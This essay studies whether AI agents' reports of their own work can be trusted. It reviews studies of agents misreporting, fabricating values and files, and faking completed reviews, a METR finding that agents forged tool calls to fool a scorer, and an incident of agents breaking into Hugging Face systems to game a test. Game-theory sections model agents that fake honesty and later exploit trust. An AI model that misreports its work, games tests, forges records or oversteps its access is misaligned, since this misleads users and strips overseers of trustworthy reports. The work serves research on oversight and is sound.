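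Precision and recall are more useful to someone deciding whether to believe a claim. FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. For the plain request, the figures were 60% and 79%. These figures imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful, so a claim had roughly an 80% chance of being faithful before the check and a 97% chance if FaithDetector didn't flag it. But FaithDetector has no access to anything missing from the records, and its standard for a faithful claim is only as good as the human annotations used to score it.

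AI judges aren't always good at spotting false claims of success. When Advani tested them on the customer-service tasks, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges relied on confident closing language. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked instead for moments when developers objected to what an agent had done. They found 16,118 such episodes in 20,574 sessions, 22.58% of which involved inaccurate self-reporting. That is about 18 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting per 100 sessions, not counting false reports that developers didn't notice or didn't mention. Agents corrected themselves without prompting in only 3% of the episodes, of any kind, where the conversation showed how the problem was resolved.

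Inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of these episodes over time, but episodes of all kinds became less frequent, so false reports may not have become more common. Yang and colleagues used some of the same sessions and found their challenged claims through Tang and colleagues' annotations, so the two studies are not independent.

Complaints posted online are even weaker evidence of frequency. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit, 10.3% of which were about agents misstating what they had done. They then asked 73 experienced users which of 23 kinds of failure they had met. How often people posted about a kind of failure was almost uncorrelated with how many of these users had experienced it. The users also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, and they rated misstated actions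 both serious and hard to notice. So a programmer who counts only the false reports she catches will probably underestimate m.

### Real results in the wrong place

Agents now also write research papers, whose readers may never see the underlying files. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced numbers in 18 such papers back to the files that the agents had produced. Of the 211 numbers that reported results, 53 lacked support. Only six of these were missing from the files altogether. The other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. In one paper, the score reported for the agent's proposed method was actually that of the baseline it was meant to beat. (The sample deliberately included many well-supported numbers, so 53 out of 211 is not an error rate.)

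A check that only searched the files for each reported number accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of them appeared somewhere in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter check that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file. It approved 85 numbers, of which 78 were properly supported. It also rejected many supported numbers, so a number it rejects isn't necessarily wrong. Because a number can appear in the files without supporting the claim, a user checking an agent's report of a test result should ask which run produced the result as well as whether it exists.

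### What developers have found

Anthropic's own tests suggest that one form of false reporting has become much rarer. Anthropic asked models to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time and the newer Claude Fable 5 only 4.6% of the time. Yet in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled the reader in 75% of its incomplete reviews. One plausible reason for the difference is that the session in Anthropic's test included the failures, whereas in OverclaimBench the agent had to keep track of files it had never opened.

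Results were worse in everyday use than in the summary test. Anthropic reviewed 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model released alongside Fable 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that in these sessions the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows a deployer's instructions to assert something it knows to be false. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-running strategic deception, but a caution in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies to such findings. The absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can sometimes tell that they are being evaluated.

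### Carelessness, habit or strategy

Nearly all the false reports described so far make the agent's work look better than it was. This could happen because the agent lost track of what it had done, because training rewarded it for reporting success, or because it adjusts its reports according to what it stands to gain.

Some of the evidence points to carelessness. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof, it sometimes restated the faulty step correctly and approved the proof. It seems to have recognised a familiar argument and described that instead of the one it was given. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tool had failed asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. This happened mostly when nothing in the tool's response indicated a failure. Agents told about the failure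 reported it honestly, and adding one sentence to the prompt cut dishonest answers about tenfold. An agent trying to protect its standing would have had as much reason to hide a failure it knew about, unless it expected to be caught.

A habit learned in training could produce the same reports even if the model isn't confused about the facts. If a grader sees only the final report, admitting a gap may earn a lower score than claiming completeness. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed graders of this kind for false claims by its earlier o3 model, and that it responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled readers in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, but nobody tested the same models without this training, so the result doesn't show that it failed. The habit could also form without any reward for false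 claims. If the training tasks were so easy that models always did what they reported, training never taught them the difference between finishing a task and saying they had finished it.

A rate of false reports measured on checked tasks also holds for similar unchecked ones if the false reports come from a fixed habit, but not if the agent adjusts its reports to what it stands to gain. The clearest recent evidence of such adjustment is an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that agents expecting a scorer to inspect their records had tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained forged tool calls. These agents were trying to get a test score rather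 than a user's trust, but forged records would also defeat FaithDetector, which assumes the records are true.

Studies that compare reports with records or outcomes can measure how often false reports occur, but they can't establish the cause. If the cause were carelessness, we would expect agents to sometimes understate their work too, so it would help to know whether they do. OverclaimBench doesn't measure this, because it puts every run that covered all the files in one category, whatever the agent wrote about its coverage.

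Experimenters can rule out ignorance as the cause of a false report by making a task fail and ensuring that the agent sees the failure. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) reports that when a file could not be downloaded, most agents hid this from the user, and many created a substitute file. Forgetfulness is a poor explanation for making up a file, but the tests can't distinguish habit from a response to incentives, because they didn't vary what the agent stood to gain.

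To test for a habit from training, researchers would need to train copies of the same model with different rewards and compare their reports. To test for a response to incentives, they would keep the model, its knowledge and the task the same, and change only what the model gains from being believed or whether anyone will check its report. An experiment on stated confidence, described in a later section, varies incentives this way. None of the rates above comes from such a design, so a user can't infer from them whether m would stay the same once she stopped checking.

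### Choosing a starting value for m

A rate from one kind of task may be wrong for another, even when its cause is known. Smyth and colleagues chose large sets of files with scattered defects because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, and they developed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude Opus. Their 80.4% therefore describes long, tedious reviews in which nothing alerts the agent to a missed file, and would be a poor guide to a task that ends with a clear error message. Rates also change between versions of a model, and even a new instruction about subagents changed them.

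The programmer could reasonably begin with a flat prior for m, which has a mean of 0.5 and allows for values as far apart as Advani's. She would then update it only on failures she has established herself, because successes carry no information about m. If she finds six failures, two of which the agent had reported as successes, her estimate of m falls to 3/8. If the agent reports success 90% of the time, she would then estimate its reliability at about 0.84. She would have to check about 40 tasks from an agent that reliable to find six failures.

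## What a good record shows when the AI gains from being trusted

An agent that gains from being trusted has a reason to report truthfully for a while, so m may change after a user has estimated it. Suppose the programmer thinks her agent is equally likely to be strategic or honest, where an honest agent always reports truthfully. She checks 20 of its reports and finds them all true. If a strategic agent would also have told the truth all 20 times, to keep getting work from her, the record is equally probable from either type. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and her belief that the agent is honest stays at 50%.

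If she instead wrongly assumes that strategic agents misreport one task in five, she calculates that such an agent would produce 20 true reports with a probability of 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, and her belief that the agent is honest rises to about 99%. The record is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from her assumption about how strategic agents behave. She can't tell from 20 true reports whether that assumption is right.

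### Why a strategic agent imitates an honest one

Economists first explained this kind of imitation with a puzzle about a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. If a competitor enters, fighting it costs the store 1 and accommodating it costs nothing, while a town without a competitor earns the store more than 1. In the last town the store has no reason to fight. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the second-to-last town would deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Every competitor should therefore enter, and the store should never fight.

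In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that this conclusion fails if competitors think there is even a small chance that the store is a tough type that always fights. Competitors then stay out of every town except a fixed number at the end, however many towns there are (Wolitzky 2024, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*). An ordinary store would fight an early competitor to pass for a tough one, so early competitors don't enter.

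The same reasoning applies to the programmer. Suppose she and the agent both know there will be 20 tasks. An honest agent always does the work properly. A strategic agent collects a fee for each task and can save effort by skipping the work and reporting it done, but she finds out afterward and stops using it. In the running example, she delegates when the probability of proper work is at least 0.7.

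On the last task, a strategic agent has nothing more to gain and skips the work, so she delegates only if she is at least 70% sure the agent is honest. If she begins at 50%, a strategic agent always does the first 18 tasks properly, so her belief stays at 50%. It does the 19th properly 43% of the time, and at that rate proper work raises her belief to 70%. In general, she is willing to delegate with k tasks left, including the current one, if her belief is at least 0.7^k. Even if she began with a 1% belief in the agent's honesty, she would delegate at first, and a strategic agent would do at least the first seven tasks properly.

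She gains overall from the imitation even if the agent was strategic all along, provided that the final betrayal is no more harmful than an ordinary failure. On each of those 18 tasks she gets 9 instead of the 6 she would get by working alone, a total gain of 54, and she then loses 7 on a skipped task.

That proviso matters most when the stakes rise. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a partner with unknown motives. The partner becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations gains by exploiting that credibility. In the usual pattern in this literature, as summarised by Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), one party first builds trust and then exploits it, which destroys trust from then on.

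Suppose a strategic agent earns a fee of 1 per task and values each task 5% less than the one before. If it stays honest, its future fees are worth 0.95/(1 − 0.95), or 19, so it will pass up any one-time gain below 19 that would lose it her business, and take any gain above that. This agent would report truthfully on two hundred tasks where lying would have gained it 2, so that record gives her no evidence that it would be honest on a task where lying would gain it 25. If the betrayal also did damage worth more than 47, for example by leaking a customer database, it would wipe out everything she had gained over the 18 good tasks.

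Low-value tasks can therefore test an agent's ability at little risk, but they don't test its honesty well. A user's trust can also become misplaced without any change in the agent, if she gives it access to something more valuable or lets it learn that she is about to switch to another provider.

### How long doubt can last

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) shows that seeing good conduct limits how long a user who starts out suspicious can doubt the AI, as long as she gives the honest type some probability.

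Call a task doubtful if, beforehand, the user puts the probability of honest conduct at 0.7 or less. The honest type behaves honestly with certainty, so when she then sees honest conduct, Bayes' rule gives

new belief in the honest type = old belief / probability she had given to honest conduct.

Each doubtful task that turns out well therefore multiplies her belief by at least 1/0.7, or 1.43. A belief of 1% grows to at least 1.4%, then 2.0%, and after 12 such tasks to 72%. A thirteenth would take it above 100%, which is impossible. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives the short general proof that the number of doubtful tasks can't exceed

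ln(prior) / ln(threshold).

With a prior of 1% and a threshold of 0.7, this bound is 12.9, so there are at most 12 doubtful tasks. They needn't be the first 12, and there may be fewer. The bound grows slowly as the user becomes more suspicious, because it depends on the logarithm of the prior. A user who gives the honest type one chance in ten thousand has at most 25 doubtful tasks, and one who gives it one in a million has at most 38.

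The bound guarantees a patient agent nearly its *Stackelberg payoff*, which is what it would earn if it could publicly commit to honesty. Suppose the agent values each task 1% less than the one before and earns nothing while the user doubts it. Even if all 12 doubtful tasks come at the start, the agent gets 0.99^12, or 89%, of what it would have earned if fully trusted from the first task.

This argument doesn't require the agent to be honest, because a strategic agent can behave honestly on the same 12 tasks and win the same trust. Wolitzky stresses that a consistently good record need not convince observers that a player is committed to good conduct, only that the conduct will continue. If the programmer expects a strategic agent to imitate an honest one, no task is doubtful, and her belief that the agent is honest can stay at 1% while she correctly trusts its next report.

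The bound also counts only tasks where the user can observe the agent's behavior. Levine and Fudenberg note that the result needs modifying when one side moves before the other, because different strategies may then look identical. A user who does the work herself never learns whether the agent would have done it honestly, so she can stay doubtful indefinitely, like the users who gave up on a good agent after one failure.

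The standard result also assumes a series of users who each care only about the present task. A single user who plans ahead may suspect that the agent will behave well only until she starts to rely on it and will then act against her, a problem Wolitzky describes for patient players in general. Such an agent would also behave well during a trial, so a longer trial doesn't refute the suspicion. The bound can be recovered if observations are noisy enough that the players sometimes end up in situations they would otherwise avoid, because the user then also learns how the agent behaves there.

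### Why imitation eventually fails

Levine and Fudenberg's bound leaves open whether a strategic agent would keep up its imitation for ever. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that it won't if users see its conduct only through noisy outcomes. Their example has two actions for each side. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, present the same payoffs as a story about a firm that chooses high or low effort and customers who choose a customised product, which requires trust, or a standard one. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell:

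| | Customer trusts the firm | Customer plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always earns the firm 1 more than high effort, and customers prefer to trust the firm only if they think high effort is more likely than not. If they met only once, the firm would choose low effort and the customer wouldn't trust it. But suppose the firm might be a committed type that always chooses high effort. Customers can't see effort, only whether the result is good, which happens, say, 90% of the time after high effort and 50% after low effort.

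In any equilibrium where customers' trust depends only on their belief about the firm's type, a strategic firm must choose low effort at least some of the time, so its results provide evidence of its type. If customers expected it to copy the committed type perfectly, they would expect the same results from both types, and no result would change their belief. The firm would then gain nothing from high effort and would choose low effort instead.

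Suppose a strategic firm slacks a quarter of the time, so that 80% of its results are good, and customers are 50% sure that the firm is committed. A good result raises this to 53% and a bad one lowers it to 33%. Customers expect a good result 85% of the time, so their average next belief is exactly 50%. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a *martingale*. Bayesian beliefs are always martingales from the believer's point of view, because someone who expected to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. If the firm is strategic, good results come only 80% of the time and the average next belief is 49%, so the customers' belief tends to drift down, although they can't see this.

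Because a probability stays between 0 and 1, a mathematical theorem guarantees that such a belief eventually settles down. It can settle strictly between 0 and 1 only if new results stop moving it, which means that customers expect nearly the same conduct from both types. They then trust the firm, and one bad result hardly affects their belief. But then the strategic firm loses almost nothing by slacking and gains 1 each time, so it slacks, which contradicts what customers expect. Their belief in the committed type must therefore go to zero when the firm is strategic. Cripps and colleagues prove this for every equilibrium of the game, including those where behaviour depends on more than the current belief.

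Their proof needs two assumptions about what users observe. *Full support* means that every result can follow from any conduct, so a single bad result never proves bad faith. *Identification* here means that different kinds of conduct produce different long-run frequencies of results. The theorem also applies only to reputations for conduct that the strategic type would prefer to abandon once trusted, such as high effort in this case.

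Without full support, a reputation can last indefinitely. If customers saw effort directly, a single lapse would expose the firm and could permanently end their trust, so the firm might never lapse. The same applies to an AI agent whose every false report is discovered. If an agent's false reports could pass for honest errors, no single report exposes it, but the reports together do.

### How both results can be true

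Levine and Fudenberg show that a patient agent secures nearly the full value of being trusted, while Cripps and colleagues show that its reputation eventually disappears. Both results can hold because they take their limits in a different order. Levine and Fudenberg fix the user's prior and consider ever more patient agents, adding up their payoffs from the start. Cripps and colleagues fix the agent's patience and let the number of tasks grow without end. If an agent values each task 1% less than the one before, the first 300 tasks provide 95% of the total value of a steady stream of fees, so it can collect nearly all of that value before its reputation fails.

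A strategic firm can even gain from customers' doubt about its type. In the example where results are good 90% or 50% of the time, a patient firm that customers knew to be strategic could earn an average payoff of at most 1.75. If customers think it might be committed, a sufficiently patient firm averages close to 2 in every equilibrium.

It can take a user a very long time to learn whether an agent is honest or strategic. Suppose an honest agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks, while a strategic one skimps on a tenth of its tasks, succeeding at half of those and 90% of the rest, for an overall reliability of 86%. A user who started from even odds, knew both reliabilities and checked every outcome would need nearly 600 tasks, on average, to become 99% sure that she had the strategic agent. *Dynamic Deception* (2016) studies a related problem, in which an informed player gradually uses up an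 advantage by acting on it, and finds that the expected time until the truth is fully revealed is infinite.

In this case slow learning does the user little harm. An agent with p = 0.86 is worth 7.6 per task to her, against 6 for working alone, so she should delegate to it even when she is sure it is strategic. Her record of checked outcomes is also converging on 0.86 already. If the agent skimps at a steady rate, the standard learning model estimates its reliability correctly without modeling its motives. The estimate goes wrong when the agent's conduct depends on how much she trusts it or on what is at stake.

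### When only exploitation reveals the type

If nobody can check an agent's reports, the identification assumption fails, so the theorem of Cripps and colleagues does not guarantee that a user who relies on those reports will ever learn the agent's type. The same is true if a strategic agent can tell which outcomes the user will check and misreports only on the others.

Even when outcomes come to light, the user may learn nothing about the agent until it is too late. The strategic agent in the 20-task example gives no evidence of its type until the 19th task, and the first evidence against it is a task it has already skipped. The agent that waits for a gain above 19 reveals itself only by taking such a gain. More evidence of the same kind would not have helped the user. No calculation from an agent's past conduct can replace an estimate of what it stands to gain from the next task.

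Noisy information lets an adviser exploit trust more than once. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to financial insiders and gurus whose private information is sometimes wrong. Because a false tip might be an honest mistake, an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

Suppose an honest guru is right 80% of the time, while a dishonest one with equally good information reverses a quarter of its tips and is right 65% of the time. If an investor is 50% sure the guru is honest, one wrong tip lowers her confidence to 36%. Three correct tips then bring it back above 50%, and the guru can deceive her again. Cripps and colleagues mention that in a game like this one, the dishonest adviser eventually reveals itself. That is consistent with the guru regaining her trust after a wrong tip, because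 her belief in its honesty can approach zero without ever reaching it.

Benabou and Laroque conclude that when truthfulness is hard to verify, restricting insiders' trading may be necessary to limit what they can gain from lying. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent would be a reward that doesn't depend on how confident its reports sound or how often the user delegates.

### When every type is tempted

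The honest type in these models stays honest however much it could gain by lying, which may be too much to expect of any agent. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) leaves this type out. Every seller in its model gains by betraying a buyer who trusts it, and the sellers differ only in how much they gain. Buyers see all past conduct and trust a seller if they think it is likely enough to exert high effort.

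Compared with working alone, the programmer gains 3 if the agent does the work properly and loses 7 if it betrays her, so Pei's formula puts her cutoff at 7/(3 + 7), or 0.7, which is her usual delegation threshold. Suppose an agent earns 1 if it skips a task she has delegated, and 1 minus the effort required if it does the work. An agent that needs 0.5 effort can average at most 0.5 if she knows how much it needs. If she thinks it might need as little as 0.2, it can average about 0.6 by sometimes working and sometimes skipping.

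In the equilibria that are best for such a seller, the seller builds a reputation with good work, exploits it, and builds it up again. The lowest-cost type also lapses at times, so a lapse doesn't prove that a seller is a worse type. Over the long run, every type except those with the highest and lowest costs does good work exactly as often as the buyer's cutoff requires, which is 70% of the time in the programmer's case. The programmer then averages 6 on the tasks she delegates, the same as if she did them herself. Her trust would match the agent's average reliability, but the agent would keep all the gains from delegation. Pei points out that this approach can't rule out other equilibria, including ones with no trust at all.

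A threat to stop using the agent may not be credible either. In the 20-task example, the strategic agent behaves well because one lapse would end the relationship. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) study a decision-maker who threatens to ignore an adviser forever after a single lie. After a lie, both would do better by starting afresh, and the adviser can foresee that. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that no agreement that survives this temptation gives the decision-maker close to her best possible payoff. She has to let the adviser benefit from what it knows, perhaps by accepting some exaggeration that she sees through. A programmer who can't easily work without her agent would probably forgive a lapse, so she has the same difficulty.

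### When concern for reputation distorts good advice

Wanting a good reputation can make a well-meaning adviser less truthful, although in the cases so far it has only made agents behave better, at least for a time. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) considers an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, but whom the decision-maker suspects of being biased towards one option.

Suppose the programmer asks an agent whether to use its developer's cloud service, which is equally likely to be the right or the wrong choice. A good agent reports its honest opinion, which is correct 90% of the time, while a biased one always recommends the service. She initially thinks the two types are equally likely. If the agent recommends the service and it turns out to be the right choice, her belief that the agent is good falls from 50% to 47%, because a biased agent was more likely to recommend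 it. If the service turns out to be the wrong choice, her belief falls to 9%. An agent that advises against the service proves that it is good, even if its advice is mistaken, because a biased agent would never give that advice.

A good agent that wants her to listen to its later advice therefore has a reason to advise against the service even when the service is the best choice. It cares about its reputation only because it wants to be useful later. Morris proves that if this concern is strong enough, the agent's advice conveys no information. Morris weighs this loss against two benefits of letting people judge advisers by their record: biased advisers moderate their advice, and decision-makers learn whom to trust. Either the benefits or the loss can be larger.

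Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003) describes a market that such concerns can destroy. A mechanic can tell whether a car needs a new engine or only a tune-up. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one replaces every engine. Suppose half of all cars need a new engine, and customers come only if they have at least a 70% chance of getting the right repair. If good mechanics were always honest, customers would keep coming until they thought the chance that the mechanic was bad exceeded 60%.

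But suppose customers think a good mechanic is 45% likely to be bad. One engine replacement would raise this to 62% and end the business, so a mechanic who cares enough about future customers would do a tune-up whatever the car needs. Customers foresee this and stay away, so business already ends when suspicion reaches 43%, the level from which one engine replacement would raise it to 60%. The same reasoning then lowers the limit to 27%, 16%, 9% and so on towards zero.

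A coding agent that charges by the amount of work could have this problem if its users suspect it of rewriting code that needs only a patch. Showing customers only a mechanic's recent jobs may not help. *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, a dissertation, finds that if customers can see enough recent jobs, mechanics who are patient enough behave as they would if customers saw the full history. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) examines which games have this problem.

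A reputation for keeping one's word allows more flexibility than a reputation for always doing the same thing. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) imagine a firm whose cost of good work varies from day to day. Doing good work for a customer who trusts it earns the firm 1 on cheap days and loses it 1 on expensive days. If 70% of days are cheap, a firm with a reputation for always doing good work averages 0.4. If customers instead believe the firm's announcements of what it will do, it could promise good work only on cheap days and average 0.7.

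Even this can fail, because customers may come to think that only dishonest firms promise good work. An honest firm then avoids promising it, which confirms their suspicion and leaves the firm with nothing. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a little uncertainty about what the firm can do removes the problem. Suppose that on 1% of days it can only do good work and on another 1% it can only do bad work, and customers don't know which days these are. Honest firms must then sometimes promise good work, so the promise counts less heavily against them, and a patient firm gets a payoff of at least about 0.67 in every equilibrium.

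An AI agent could build a reputation of this kind by announcing whether it will review every file or only a sample, and then doing the review it announced. An agent that often announces partial reviews could still be useful if its announcements are accurate. But later users must be able to find out whether the agent did what it said. The experimenters detected the false claims of full review in OverclaimBench because they had logged which files each agent opened, information that an ordinary reader of the review would not have.

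### Who holds an AI's reputation

Economists developed these results for firms and advisers, which last a long time, want repeat business, and remain recognisable from one transaction to the next. With an AI agent, the party that acts, the party that earns the fee and the party whose name the user knows can all be different. The theory's predictions depend on which of them has the long-run interest.

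Imitation of honest agents is a problem mainly with agents that value the future, and a single copy of a model working in one session may not. If it keeps no memory and gains nothing from what the user does later, it has no reason to build up trust for later use. A strategic copy of this kind would misreport whenever doing so benefited it within the session. The programmer would get more false reports, but her checks would also be more informative, since 20 true reports on tasks where the copy would have benefited from lying would be real evidence of honesty.

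Copies of the same model share whatever dispositions training gave it, so one user's experience is evidence for another, at least when they use it in similar ways. Sharing records also increases what a model, or its developer, loses if the model is caught. In the earlier calculation, one user's future business was worth 19. If she keeps a betrayal to herself, the agent profits from any betrayal that gains it more than 19. If she tells a hundred users like her, and they all leave too, it would need to gain more than 1,900. Pooled records still can't expose a model that imitates honesty perfectly with everyone, but they make it profitable to keep up the imitation for longer.

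Training could produce similar behavior even in a model with no long-run aims. If developers keep the versions that users return to, they select for conduct that brings users back, including truthful reports on whatever users tend to check. The resulting model would have a good record for the same reason that a strategic agent would. But a model with a trained habit might not exploit trust as Sobel's theory predicts. It might report truthfully on an unusually valuable task because the task resembles those in training, or misreport on a trivial one because nobody ever checked that kind of task. The programmer would then learn more from how closely a new task resembles the ones she has checked than from what the agent stands to gain.

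The developer fits the theory best. It earns fees over years, sells to many users under one name, and can lose them all after a scandal. Levine and Fudenberg's reasoning implies that a patient developer can gain by selling honest agents even to suspicious customers, provided the customers can see how the agents behave. The reasoning of Cripps and colleagues implies that the developer will be tempted to save money on kinds of honesty whose absence looks like ordinary error. Even a developer that wants an honest model may fail to train one, and the model could habitually misreport without the developer knowing. A user who trusts the developer is therefore relying on its competence as well as its incentives.

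New versions make the record even harder to interpret, because an update may change whether the agent is honest or strategic. Suppose the programmer is 99% sure that her agent is honest, and each update has a 10% chance of replacing it with an agent drawn at random from a population in which half are honest. After one update, she should be 94% sure that it is honest. If she had instead been 99% sure that the agent was strategic, her belief that it is honest should rise from 1% to 6%.

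This renewed uncertainty can make reputations last. In the theorem of Cripps and colleagues, a reputation fails because the user's belief settles down and a single lapse then does the agent almost no harm. If the type might always have changed, her belief never fully settles, so each outcome still affects it and a strategic agent has a continuing reason to behave well. Wolitzky reports a 2012 result by Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson that makes this precise. If the type has a small fixed chance of being redrawn in each period, then from any point onwards the agent is guaranteed the same payoff as it would have been at the start if the prior had been multiplied by that chance. With a prior of 1% and a 1% chance of a redraw per task, the multiplied prior is one in ten thousand, and the earlier formula gives at most 25 doubtful tasks instead of 12.

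The agent's reputation can also last if users see only the most recent periods, as in a 2014 model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz that Wolitzky describes. Users' trust rises gradually with the time since the last betrayal they can see. Once its visible record is completely clean, the agent always betrays them, and the cycle begins again.

A user who discounts old outcomes adapts faster when the system changes, but she also gives less weight to old deception, and a strategic agent can plan on that. A developer could get the same benefit by giving a model that had misled its users a new version number and changing little else. The programmer can limit the damage by discounting an agent's earlier successes and failures after an update, while keeping any deliberate deception on the developer's record until she has evidence that the developer has dealt with the cause.

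## Deciding whether to act on an AI's stated confidence

A user can gain from an agent's stated confidence even when its record is too poor to justify delegating. Suppose the programmer's agent succeeds at 90% of the tasks that are easy for it and 30% of those that are hard for it. Sixty percent of her tasks are easy for it, but she can't tell which. Its overall reliability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%, below her threshold of 70%. If she goes by the record, she does everything herself and earns 6 per task. If the agent told her truthfully which tasks were easy, she could delegate those, earning an average of 8 on each, and do the rest herself, which would bring her overall average to 7.2. Its stated confidence is worth up to 1.2 per task to her. But an agent that earns a fee whenever she delegates has a reason to express confidence every time.

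### The rules of the Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues call their model of this conflict the Confidence Game. Its agent has the two hidden traits described earlier, honesty and ability, where ability is the share of tasks that are easy for it. Neither trait changes. The user starts with a probability for each trait and assumes the two traits are unrelated.

When a task arrives, the agent privately learns its true chance of success, which is either high or low, and reports a high or low chance to the user. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic agent considers its fees when choosing what to report. A *bluff* is a high report on a hard task, where the true chance is low. The user then delegates the task or does it herself. Only if she delegates does the agent earn its fee and the user see a result. She then updates her beliefs, and the next round begins.

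The user considers only the current task when she decides, so she never delegates just to learn about the agent. A strategic agent's ability doesn't affect its motives, because once it knows how hard the task is, its fees depend only on what it reports, how the task turns out and what the user believes.

Here a single result can change the user's beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability in opposite directions, unlike in the previous section's reputation models, which had only one trait to update.

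### Reading a high report on the last task

In the last round, a strategic agent has no later fees to protect. If the user delegates only after high reports, it always sends one. Write h for her probability that the agent is honest. High reports then come from all the easy tasks and from the hard tasks of strategic agents, so

share of high reports that come from easy tasks = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − h)).

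If half of agents are honest, this share is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. The chance of success after a high report is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which is also 75%, so she should delegate. If only 20% are honest, the share falls to 65% and the chance of success to 69%, so she should do the task herself. She breaks even when 25% are honest, because two-thirds of high reports then come from easy tasks and the chance of success is exactly 70%.

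Bluffing hurts her even when she is right to delegate. When half of agents are honest, following the reports earns her an average of 6.4 per task, compared with 6 for ignoring the agent. That gain of 0.4 is a third of the 1.2 she would gain if all reports were honest.

If the agent were much more able, she might delegate whatever it reported. An agent that finds 80% of tasks easy succeeds 78% of the time overall, which is above her threshold. But she would ignore a low report only if she thought the agent was fairly likely to be strategic. If she knew it was honest, a low report would mean a 30% chance of success, and she would do the task herself.

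Economists call messages like these *cheap talk* because the sender loses nothing by sending them, they bind nobody, and the listener can't verify them when it has to act. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an informed sender whose interests differ from the listener's will, in equilibrium, reveal only a range that contains the truth. Closer interests allow more informative messages. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) calculates these ranges for a quantity between 0 and 1. If the adviser wants the listener to act as though the quantity were 0.04 higher than it is, its advice can distinguish at most four ranges. If the difference is 0.12, its advice can convey only whether the quantity is above or below 0.26. *Truthful AI Advisors* also argues that cheap talk suits language models better than theories in which the sender commits to a reporting rule beforehand,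 because a model usually gives its advice after seeing the input and can't bind itself to a rule that others could verify.

A fee-seeking agent's interests are further from the user's than in either of these cases, because it benefits from getting the work however likely it is to fail. Reports of high confidence carry information in the Confidence Game only because some agents are honest. If every agent were strategic, those reports would carry none, and the user's trust would stay at 66%.

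### How one result changes two beliefs

The example so far assumed that the user knows the agent's ability. Suppose instead that she thinks the agent is equally likely to be able, finding 80% of tasks easy, or less able, finding 40% easy. Half of agents are honest. The average is still 60%, so the calculation for the current task is the same. The table shows what she believes after one round, if strategic agents always report high, and how likely success would be if the next report were high too.

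| What the user has seen | Agent is honest | Agent is able | Chance of success after another high report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| High report, then a success | 45% | 63% | 76% |
| High report, then a failure | 15% | 38% | 65% |
| Low report, so she did the task | 100% | 25% | 90% |

Her belief that the agent is honest falls overall, despite the success, because strategic agents send more high reports. The report alone lowers this belief from 50% to 37.5%, and the success brings it only part of the way back. Honest agents produce a high report and a success 54% of the time, and strategic ones 66% of the time, so the posterior is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.66), or 45%. For a high report and a failure, the figures are 6% and 34%, so the posterior is 15%.

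A low report proves that the agent is honest, since no strategic agent would send one here, but it also makes the agent look less able. Honesty matters more for the next task, so an agent that admits it can't do a task gives up one fee but earns her full confidence in its next high report.

### Why honest reporting is not an equilibrium

Honest reporting by every agent can't be an equilibrium in either round. If the user believed all the agents, she would take a high report to mean an easy task. Easy tasks fail one time in ten, so she would attribute any failure to bad luck rather than dishonesty. A strategic agent with a hard task could then report high, collect the fee and probably fail, without harming its reputation. A truthful low report would lose it the fee and reveal that the task was hard, which would lower her estimate of its ability, so the agent does better by bluffing.

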